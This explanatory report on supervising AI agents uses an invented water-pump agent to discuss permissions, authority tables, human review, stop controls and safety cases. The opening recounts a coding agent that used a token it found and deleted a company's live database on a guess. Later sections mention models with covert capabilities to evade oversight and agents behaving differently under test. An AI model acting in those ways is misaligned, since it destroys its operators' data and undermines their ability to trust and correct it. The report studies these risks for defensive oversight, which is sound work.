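Abdelwahab thinks a token with the right scope existed and that Railway's design made it too easy to choose the wrong one. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, points out that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. PocketOS wanted a token for changing internet address settings in the live system, and any token that could do that could also delete the live database. A narrower token would therefore not have prevented this deletion once the agent had found the token. Keeping the token out of the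 agent's reach would have prevented it, and the 48-hour delay would have given PocketOS time to undo it.

The agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not read Railway's documentation, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Whether or not the choice came about that way, a safeguard is not a control if it depends on an agent guessing correctly.

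The water company could have the same problem. Its agent reads maintenance records, and a contractor might have typed the password for the valve controls into a work order. The company should search for such passwords and remove them before the agent starts.

### Identity, permissions and reversible actions

Singapore's framework, launched on 22 January 2026, offers fairly detailed advice on permissions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. A second version followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework covers limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and what users need to know. It is guidance, so its effect depends on whether companies follow it.

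IMDA recommends that companies give each agent its own identity, tie that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keep it on a central list. If the pump agent shared the duty engineer's login, investigators could not tell whether the agent or the engineer had slowed a pump, and the company could not cut off the agent without also locking out the engineer.

An agent should have only the access its task requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. Its permissions should normally expire, the agent should not be able to pass them on, and they should not exceed those of the person who grants them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies this to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists which employee records the agent may use and sets the maximum total payout. Separate hardware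 blocks anything the credential does not allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

Permissions should also favour actions that somebody can undo. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. If a battery overheats, the agent proposes a cause, and other software checks the proposal and tests the remedy in a simulator. The agent may then reduce the vehicle's power within a cap, and an operator can reverse the reduction. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and passes the case to a person.

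The water company should work out how long it has to reverse each command before the effect becomes permanent. The engineer can return a pump to its old speed in seconds, but that won't help people who have already drunk dirty water.

### A table of authority

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). It describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least cautious. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or after failures. At the fourth, a person only observes or audits the results later.

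One agent can work at several of these levels. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show how safe this arrangement is.

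The water company could sort its agent's commands in a similar way. The figures here are invented.

| Authority | What the agent may do | What people and other software do |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Read sensors; change a pump's speed by up to 5% within the permitted range | Separate software checks and logs each change; an engineer audits a sample every week |
| Act and report | Make larger changes within the range; order a routine inspection | Separate software checks each change first; the duty engineer reads the report within 30 minutes |
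| Ask first | Slow a pump when the record of open mains is out of date; order work that takes a pump out of service | The duty engineer approves, changes or rejects the request |
| Never | Slow a pump while the district's other main is closed; leave the permitted range; silence an alarm; alter its own permissions; use another person's login | Separate software blocks the command and alerts the engineer |

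The 5% limit has a loophole, because ten reductions of 4% within an hour would cut a pump's speed by about a third without the agent having to report anything. The limit therefore has to cover the total change over a period as well as each step.

Suppose 160 of the 200 daily changes need no report, 35 need a report and five need approval. If the engineer spends two minutes on each report and six on each approval request, the work takes 100 minutes a day. Checking all 200 changes at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. The saving depends on the 160 unreported changes being as harmless as they appeared in the hazard analysis.

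### The model as an insider

A good record might justify moving some commands from "ask first" to "act and report", but an argument by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggests a limit to this. In an article on the social network X on 10 October 2026, he wrote that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, a term security specialists use for the danger from people who already have legitimate access. As Constantin reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026), the argument is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, so it does not assume that models are malicious. Nadella adds that a company remains responsible for the models it uses, whatever the supplier has promised.

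Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that what a model can access is controlled from outside the model. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. Companies should decide for themselves what a model may do, test the whole system continually, and audit it without relying on the model under review. They should also be able to contain and stop a model, and should tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

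Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it sells software that manages agents' identities, but its reasoning is sound and matches how companies treat trusted people. A finance director with 20 years of honest service still needs a second signature on a large payment. Similarly, a long clean record could justify fewer human checks on the pump agent, but it should not move any command out of the "never" row. Those commands are there because of the harm they could do, and no practical amount of good work can rule out a rare mistake or an intruder.

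### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The "report" and "ask" rows depend on the duty engineer's attention. IMDA warns of automation bias, which is trusting an automated system too much, and of alert fatigue, in which people stop reading requests properly because they receive so many. Automation bias is likely to get worse as agents improve. If one change in 10,000 is hazardous, an engineer who checked all 200 changes each day would see a hazardous one about every 50 days, after approving thousands of sound ones.

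People can check an agent's work carefully and still miss its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but these checks often could not have exposed the defect, and sometimes people misread the evidence they had produced. How often they found the defect varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same. In the hilltop case, an engineer might similarly confirm that the pump speed is within range and the pressure reading is normal without noticing the stuck sensor. Comparing that sensor with its neighbours or ringing the repair crew could reveal the fault.

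Better displays of an agent's work may help reviewers less than managers expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf. People who read a list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager who measured only review time and staff satisfaction could therefore mistake such a display for a clear success.

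These studies involved coding and question-answering, so their results should not be applied directly to a control room. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or theory. Companies still depend heavily on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate results. In 68%, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which at least limits how far a mistake can spread.

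The same paper cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 200 changes a day, that would be about 78 reviews compared with 59. A company choosing between two agents should ask how much checking each one needs, because agents with nearly equal test scores can require very different levels of staffing. A water company would need reliability far above 76%, and these figures don't show how much review that would take.

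*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work and need to supervise agents while they are operating. IMDA accepts that continuously supervising everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. To act on both points, a company has to choose a few actions for people to supervise closely and use other controls for the rest.

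### What a 30-minute delay lets through

When an agent acts first and reports afterwards, it keeps working until somebody reads the report. If it makes *r* changes an hour and the delay is *t* hours, it makes *r* × *t* further changes. At 200 changes a day, or about 8.3 an hour, it makes about four more during a 30-minute delay. In the hilltop case, 40 minutes passed before the engineer corrected the pump, which was enough time for five or six more changes.

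These are averages, and the agent probably makes the most changes when demand is shifting fastest. If it makes 30 changes in the hour before breakfast, 15 will get through in half an hour. Those changes may also be related, because an agent that relies on a frozen pressure reading could repeat the same mistake and push the pressure steadily lower.

To let only one further change through on average, the company would have to cut the delay to about seven minutes. Slowing the agent down may be cheaper. After a large change, separate software could hold any further changes to that district until the engineer has read the report. This would cause little trouble overnight but might be a nuisance during the morning peak. Neither measure would help with a pressure wave or a nine-second deletion.

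### Operating indicators

Managers need to know whether supervision still works months after the launch. A handful of figures can show them.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Share of the agent's actions that reach a working monitor | A pump whose records show changes that the monitor missed |
| Time from alert to intervention | Minutes from the alarm to the corrective command | Longer than the hazard takes to cause harm |
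| Review load | Number of checks per shift, multiplied by the minutes each one needs | More minutes than the engineer has |
| Exceptions | Number of limits waived or alarms muted, and the age of the oldest | An exception that has outlived its reason |
| Override rate and response time | Share of requests that engineers reject or change, and how long they take | Almost no rejections, and answers within seconds |

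Average response times can mislead too. If an engineer answers nine alerts in two minutes each and the tenth in 40, the average is under six minutes, but the 40-minute delay may be the one that made people ill. The company should track its slowest responses separately. It should also measure coverage against the pumps' own records, because a list from the agent may leave out the actions that matter.

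Organisations usually pay too little attention to exceptions. For example, a range that a manager widened for a dry summer may still apply in November, when nobody would approve it. Reading the indicators together helps reveal correlated control drift, in which several safeguards loosen at once.

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, but this rate is hard to interpret by itself. Engineers may reject almost nothing because the agent is good or because they have stopped reading the requests. Managers can check by planting bad requests that cannot reach the pumps, much as airport security managers add images of weapons to X-ray screens. If engineers catch 14 out of 20, the company has a rough estimate of how well its reviews work. Managers should tell staff that they do this, and should respond to a poor result by improving the design of the job, because punishing the engineer would create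 another moral crumple zone.

### Who may stop the agent

Nadella says an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task, and compares this power to an emergency brake. The water company should authorise many people to stop the agent and very few to restart it, because an unnecessary stop wastes some electricity, while a late one may let dirty water into people's homes. The duty engineer or a repair crew should be able to suspend the agent without asking a manager. Only the manager who answers for the agent should be able to restart it, once somebody has found out what went wrong.

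An organisation has to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into a chat window only gives the agent another instruction, which it might not follow. Closing the agent's program is better, but any password it has copied remains valid. To suspend the agent fully, the organisation has to cancel its credentials and set the pump controls to refuse its commands.

The company also has to decide what the pumps do when the agent stops. IMDA advises blocking an action by default if the people who should approve it are unreachable, and Nowaczyk's vehicle agent does nothing when a check fails. Doing nothing is sensible for a database because it preserves the data, but a pump that stays at its night speed as morning demand rises will cause low pressure. Control should therefore pass to a conventional automatic controller with fixed rules when the agent stops, or when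 it requests approval to speed up a pump and nobody answers.

Engineers must also remember how to run the network themselves. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over routine work, leaving a company unable to cope when the agent fails. Running one shift a month without the agent would keep people in practice and test the fallback controller.

Written authority to stop the agent may not be enough. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, observes that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. If an engineer suspends the agent on a false alarm and then has to explain the resulting electricity bill to three managers, colleagues will learn to wait before stopping it. The number of stops, including mistaken ones, is therefore worth tracking, because a year without any may mean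 that people are afraid to stop the agent.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. The researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this to five habits. Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, stay aware of front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The same habits may seem desirable in AI agents.

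In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that agent designers should learn from organisation science, including Weick and Sutcliffe's work on resilience, but adapt its principles for machines. Agents based on language models have no human experience to draw on and do not consistently keep to an assigned role over long exchanges. The proposal is preliminary, and Xian and colleagues do not test it on a working system.

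At the water company, some of the habits can be built into the system. Software can treat every blocked command as a small failure and record it for the engineer, and the fallback controller helps the network recover from surprises. Instructing the agent to worry about failure would probably produce more warnings and add to alert fatigue. Letting the best-informed party decide is even harder to build in, because the agent has more data than anyone in the control room, but in the hilltop case the repair crew knew the one fact that mattered. This habit is more useful as a rule for people that lets a junior crew member overrule the agent.

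Researchers identified the habits by studying organisations that already had good records, so it is difficult to tell which habits caused the success. Those organisations train their staff intensively and keep plenty of them on duty, so a water company with one engineer on the night shift cannot get the same results by adopting the same slogans.

Herrmann describes a choice between using only highly reliable AI and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. Herrmann finds the second option attractive because it keeps people's skills in use. The evidence on missed errors suggests limiting that option to hazards that develop slowly, such as a reservoir that takes hours to empty.

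Xian and colleagues offer a way to judge any principle. It is worth adopting if the system's expected performance across a set of tasks is better with it than under the existing arrangement. A safety manager has to choose the measure of performance carefully, because a principle could improve the average by saving energy every day while making a rare disaster more likely. Counting only disasters would not work either, because at about seven hazardous changes a year, the company could compare two groups of pumping stations for several years without seeing a clear difference. It would learn sooner by counting blocked commands and late interventions, provided these become more common before serious harm occurs.

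## What would a safety case for an AI agent have to show?

The water company now has a hazard analysis, a table of authority and some indicators of how well its engineers supervise the agent. Someone still has to decide whether these are enough to justify switching the agent on. In several dangerous industries, companies support this kind of decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

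### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Earlier that day a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another failed, and the escaping gas ignited. The platform had a permit system to pass on such information, but staff had stopped following it properly. In the hilltop case, too, a crew changed the equipment and whoever was running it did not find out.

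A government inspector had visited the platform that June and missed the problems with the permits. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that occasional inspections could not establish whether a platform was safe. He recommended that each operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. The nuclear and chemical industries already had similar documents. Cullen wanted operators to use the exercise to satisfy themselves that their platforms were safe before satisfying the regulator.

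### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most safety cases contain claims, evidence and arguments. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot slow a pump that feeds a district while the district's other main is closed". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a report of 3,000 simulated closures in which the checking software blocked the command every time. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

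Writers of safety cases are most likely to skimp on the argument, because the connection between the evidence and the claim often looks obvious. Here that connection depends on three further claims: that every command passes through the checking software, that the software at the pumps is the version the engineers tested, and that the record of closed mains is accurate. The company can support the first by searching for stray passwords and the second by comparing version numbers. The third is weak because crews log closures by hand. The company might therefore fit sensors that report each valve's position, in which case writing the safety case would have improved the design.

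### A short case for the pump agent

The top claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to change pump settings and raise maintenance orders within its operating envelope. The operating envelope is the set of tasks, conditions and limits the company has approved for the agent. For the pump agent, it might include a named version of the model, the permitted range of speeds, live readings from every pressure sensor, demand no higher than last summer's peak, and an engineer on duty. If a sensor freezes or the supplier changes the model, the agent is outside its envelope and the safety case no longer covers it.

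Four subclaims support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| *The agent:* this version proposes a hazardous change less than once in 10,000 changes | A trial in which the agent only recommends settings; simulated droughts, closures and sensor faults | Mild weather during the trial; evaluation awareness |
| *Its limits:* separate software stops the commands that the agent must never give | Tests of every rule, including with missing or out-of-date records | A closure that nobody logged |
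| *Its supervisors:* an engineer can notice and correct each slow hazard in time | Results of planted requests; the slowest response times; night staffing | Two emergencies at once |
| *Its fallback:* the conventional controller takes over safely whenever the agent stops | Rehearsed switchovers during the morning peak | A controller that relies on the same faulty sensor |

The case also has to explain how the subclaims combine. Suppose the agent proposes a hazardous change once in 10,000 changes and the checking software stops 99 out of every 100 hazardous changes. One hazardous change in every million changes would then get through, or about one every 14 years. This holds only if the agent and the software fail independently, so the company has to show that the software does not rely on the same pressure sensors as the agent.

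Most of the table is about things other than the AI model. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around an AI component before the component itself, because nobody can fully specify or explain what the component does. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reach a similar view in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, which draws on 22 demonstration projects. They point out that an autonomous ship depends on ports, maintenance and navigation services, and that its interactions with them can create dangerous situations. A safety case for the pump agent would likewise be incomplete if it left out the repair crews.

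"Acceptably safe" also needs a standard. In Britain the company would have to show that it had reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means comparing the agent with the alternatives, including leaving the pumps to engineers and the conventional controller. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators of AI often have to argue by comparison because there is no agreed right answer to judge the system against. They add that the existing arrangement may never have had a formal safety assessment. If the company has never measured how often its engineers choose a hazardous setting, it cannot support a claim that the agent is no worse. It could collect that figure during the trial, while people still make the changes.

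### How much trouble-free running is enough

The first subclaim contains a number, so the company can work out how much evidence it needs. Let *p* be the probability that any one change is hazardous. If the changes are independent, the probability that *n* changes in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants a clean run so long that an agent with a rate of *p* or worse would complete it at most 5% of the time:

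(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a rate of one in 10,000, dividing 3 by the rate gives the earlier figure of 30,000 changes, or 150 days.

The test is hard to pass. An agent whose true rate of hazardous changes is one in 20,000, half the rate the company allows, still has a 78% chance of making at least one in 30,000 changes. One hazardous change raises the requirement to about 47,400 changes in total, or 237 days. If managers then correct the agent, they should restart the count, because the corrected agent is a new version. They would be tempted to carry on counting instead, or to explain the event away.

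The calculation also makes two assumptions that probably don't hold for the pump agent. The first is that changes are independent. If the agent makes changes in runs of ten that all depend on the same sensor readings, 30,000 changes may count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the company could claim a rate below one in 1,000 at best. The second is that conditions in the trial match those in later use. Slowing a pump is most dangerous when the district's other main is closed, which the agent would encounter about once a day on the earlier invented figures. The 150 days would include about 150 such cases, and even if the agent got every one right, the company could conclude only that it goes wrong in fewer than one in 50 of them.

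Simulation can fill some of this gap, since engineers can stage 3,000 closures in a few days. But the results are only as reliable as the simulator, and the agent may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days, each version makes 12,000 changes. Even if none of them is hazardous, the company can conclude only that the version's rate of hazardous changes is below about one in 4,000, which could mean 18 a year. The company will also not finish collecting this evidence until the day the supplier withdraws that version.

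The company could insist on a fixed version for longer. It could also run the same version at three similar stations and collect 36,000 changes in 60 days, if the stations differ enough for their results to count separately. Or it could base more of its safety case on the limits, because the evidence for them still holds after a change of model as long as the checking software stays the same.

The company might also argue that the new model is similar enough to the old one for part of the old model's record to still apply. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes this kind of argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of customers in April 2026. It argues that earlier models had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous goals of their own, so a successor from a similar process probably did not either. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before,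 because capability had increased more than it had between previous releases. A water company usually knows less than the developer about what has changed, so it should be even more cautious.

### The nuclear sandbox

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tested how well safety cases suit AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a seven-month project with other regulators and four nuclear companies. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. The participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: that the system's requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

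They considered two uses, both of which involve classifying images. In the first, AI examines X-ray pictures of welds and picks out those that show unacceptable defects. A qualified radiographer then reviews every picture with a serious defect and a sample of the rest. In the second, AI helps characterise nuclear waste. It either estimates from video how runny a sludge is, so that an operator can decide how far to fill a container, or picks out items for sorting, which a conventional radiation detector then checks.

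ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would conflict with existing rules. It says this finding rests on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position. It also says that whether either system is safe enough will depend on the detailed design.

This is encouraging for image classifiers but provides little evidence about agents. Both systems do one task, and neither learns after training. An expert can check the AI's result against the weld picture, and ONR notes that such results are easier to validate than those of a general-purpose generative model. Testing also takes fewer trials. The industry's standard for weld inspection is to find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation as for the pumps, a system meets that standard if it finds all of 29 known defects. The pump agent needs a thousand times as many trials because it acts far more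 often and a much smaller share of its actions may go wrong. Unlike a classifier, it also changes the state of the network it will read next.

ONR is more cautious about AI whose failure would have serious consequences. It says the research it commissioned has so far found no suitable way to assure such systems on their own, but that companies can use AI in many roles if they combine it with other technology. Examples of such technology are the radiation detector in the sorting system and the water company's mechanical pressure valve.

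The project also showed that a supplier's AI can be hard to assess. ONR expects a nuclear company to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge whether a contractor's AI is adequate, but says the skills to do this are scarce in the industry. A supplier may also withhold evidence to protect its intellectual property. The water company could therefore have the right four subclaims but lack the skills or evidence to support the first.

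### Anthropic's risk reports

The best public evidence about a model often comes from its developer. Anthropic has published several reports on the danger that its own models might act against the company's intentions, and these are partial safety cases. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no other developer that had prepared a complete document of this kind. They called it a "risk report" because it described the level of risk as they saw it, whereas "safety case" might imply that they had achieved a level fixed in advance. The reports therefore lack a safety case's usual top claim, that the system meets a stated standard.

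The April 2026 update separates whether the model would attempt something harmful from whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security, a division similar to that between the pump agent and its limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the company has identified enough of the ways harm could occur. It also lists the argument's limitations.

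The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without detection. The absence of observed sabotage is reassuring only if this claim holds, because otherwise Anthropic might have missed it. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Similarly, the pump agent's clean record is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught a hazardous change.

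The water company could use little of this in its own safety case. Anthropic is concerned with catastrophic outcomes, and the April update explicitly excludes "honest mistakes", which are most of what the water company has to worry about. A developer's finding that a model is unlikely to sabotage safety research does not show that the model will notice a frozen sensor.

The reports have nevertheless exposed problems. In April Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also revealed that filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons had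 not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. A safety case that cited those filters would have been wrong throughout that time, however well they performed in tests. A safety case therefore has to show that its controls are switched on, as well as that they work when tested.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. He does so presuming that the company is not leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

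### Outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has been able to check some of it. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. METR and an internal team at Anthropic agreed with the pilot's assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. METR's (2026) review of the February version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to send it a revised version in March, and METR published its reviews of both.

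A review's value depends on what the reviewer saw and who controlled the text, and both have varied. In September 2026, METR published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the most thorough.

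| Work by METR | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| AI research, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, though METR could say so |

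The November work found a problem that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public August report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

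METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review therefore accepts the report's top claim, but a supporting claim was stated more firmly than its evidence allowed. Such an error matters most in a document that companies will reuse, because the next version may start from the overstated claim.

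METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's account of what it shows.

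Developers have begun to give evaluators a more permanent place inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. They will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

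The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. An examiner's authority comes from the law, and a bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on Anthropic's continued consent. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law covers developers, so it will not require an audit of a water company's safety case for the agent it builds on their models.

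### Dynamic safety cases

A traditional safety case can go unrevised until the next design change, but an AI model may change without the deployer's agreement. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. One response is a dynamic safety case, in which software links each claim to operating data and flags the claim when the data stop supporting it.

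The water company's subclaim about supervisors might depend on the slowest response to an alarm in the past month. If the hazard analysis shows that low pressure becomes dangerous after 30 minutes and one response took 40 minutes, the software marks the subclaim as unsupported. The company then narrows the agent's authority, perhaps by making it ask before every large change, until somebody has dealt with the cause of the delay.

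An organisation needs to notice quickly when a safety case no longer applies. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each claim and measuring "invalidation latency", which is roughly how long a claim stays in force after one of its assumptions has failed. Suppose the supplier replaces the pump agent's model overnight. If managers compare version numbers at a monthly meeting, the agent could make 6,000 changes under a safety case that no longer applies to it, compared with about eight if software makes the comparison every hour. Deciding which changes should trigger a fresh approval is part of management of change.

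Operating data can also justify relaxing a control. ONR suggests that companies start with stricter controls while they are unsure how reliable an AI system is, and remove those that experience shows to be unnecessary. The pump agent might begin by asking permission for every change above 2%, and have that threshold raised to 5% after a summer without problems.

A dynamic case is still limited to what the company measures. It would have missed the hilltop fault unless somebody had thought to check for readings that never change. A screen full of green claims may also make people less likely to question the argument, which software cannot do for them. If staff can adjust the thresholds, they may loosen them whenever a claim turns red, so the company should treat each adjustment as an exception with an owner and an expiry date.

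### The Nimrod review and Leveson's critique

The most damaging evidence against safety cases comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably because fuel reached a hot air duct after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found many errors in it. The contractor, BAE Systems, had presented its work as finished while leaving about 40% of the hazards open. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

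A company could easily make the same assumption about an agent with a good record, which is another reason to work out how little a clean record shows. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write them, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the equipment is safe.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, makes a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), so an engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also notes that few studies have tested whether safety cases reduce accidents.

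The point about evidence is hard to answer. Serious gas leaks on British offshore platforms have become less common since the 1990s, but operators made many other changes in those years, so nobody can say how much of the decline is due to safety cases. The same problem applies to most large reforms in safety law, including the alternatives to safety cases.

Defenders have a better answer on bias, because they have developed safety cases that record doubts alongside claims. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, proposed that confidence in a claim should grow only as engineers eliminate specific reasons to doubt it. The last column of the pump agent's table is a simple version of this. The company could have a separate team add to that column, and allow the launch only when the accountable director has a written answer to each entry. Hazard analysis would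 supply many of the entries, so the company can use Leveson's method inside a safety case.

This works only if the challengers have time, expertise and nothing to gain from the launch. The review also criticised the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for failing to do its job properly. To check whether the challengers are reading closely, a director could borrow the method for testing engineers' reviews and plant a few errors in a draft, such as a staffing figure that does not match the rota.

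## How should changes to an agent, and by an agent, be approved?

A safety case covers the pump agent as it was when the director approved it. Afterwards, the supplier may replace the model, a manager may widen the permitted range, and the agent will make 200 changes a day to the pumps. Chemical companies use a procedure called management of change (MoC) to review and approve changes to a hazardous operation before anyone makes them.

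### The Flixborough bypass

The need for such a procedure was one of the main lessons of an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in England. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a plant where hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed through six linked reactors. In March 1974 the fifth reactor leaked, and staff found a crack two metres long. Managers decided to remove the reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Workers drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, built it in about 30 hours and propped it on scaffolding. The plant was running again by 1 April. On 1 June the pipe burst and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people.

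The pipe had the right dimensions, but nobody had worked out how the pressure inside would twist it at its bends. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody pressure-tested it after installation. Turney reports a test with nitrogen at 9 bar, but even if that test took place, the pressure was too low to reveal the problem. Later calculations showed that the pipe's flexible joints would fail at a little over 10 bar, below the 11 bar at which the plant's relief valve would open. The British Standard called for a test at 14.3 bar. Without such a test, the pipe's two months of trouble-free running were weak evidence that it was safe.

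Investigators never established for certain what made the pipe fail that afternoon. Suggested causes include a fire on a nearby pipe and water mixing with the hot liquid. The official inquiry nevertheless blamed the modification, which it said had "destroyed" the integrity of a well-designed plant.

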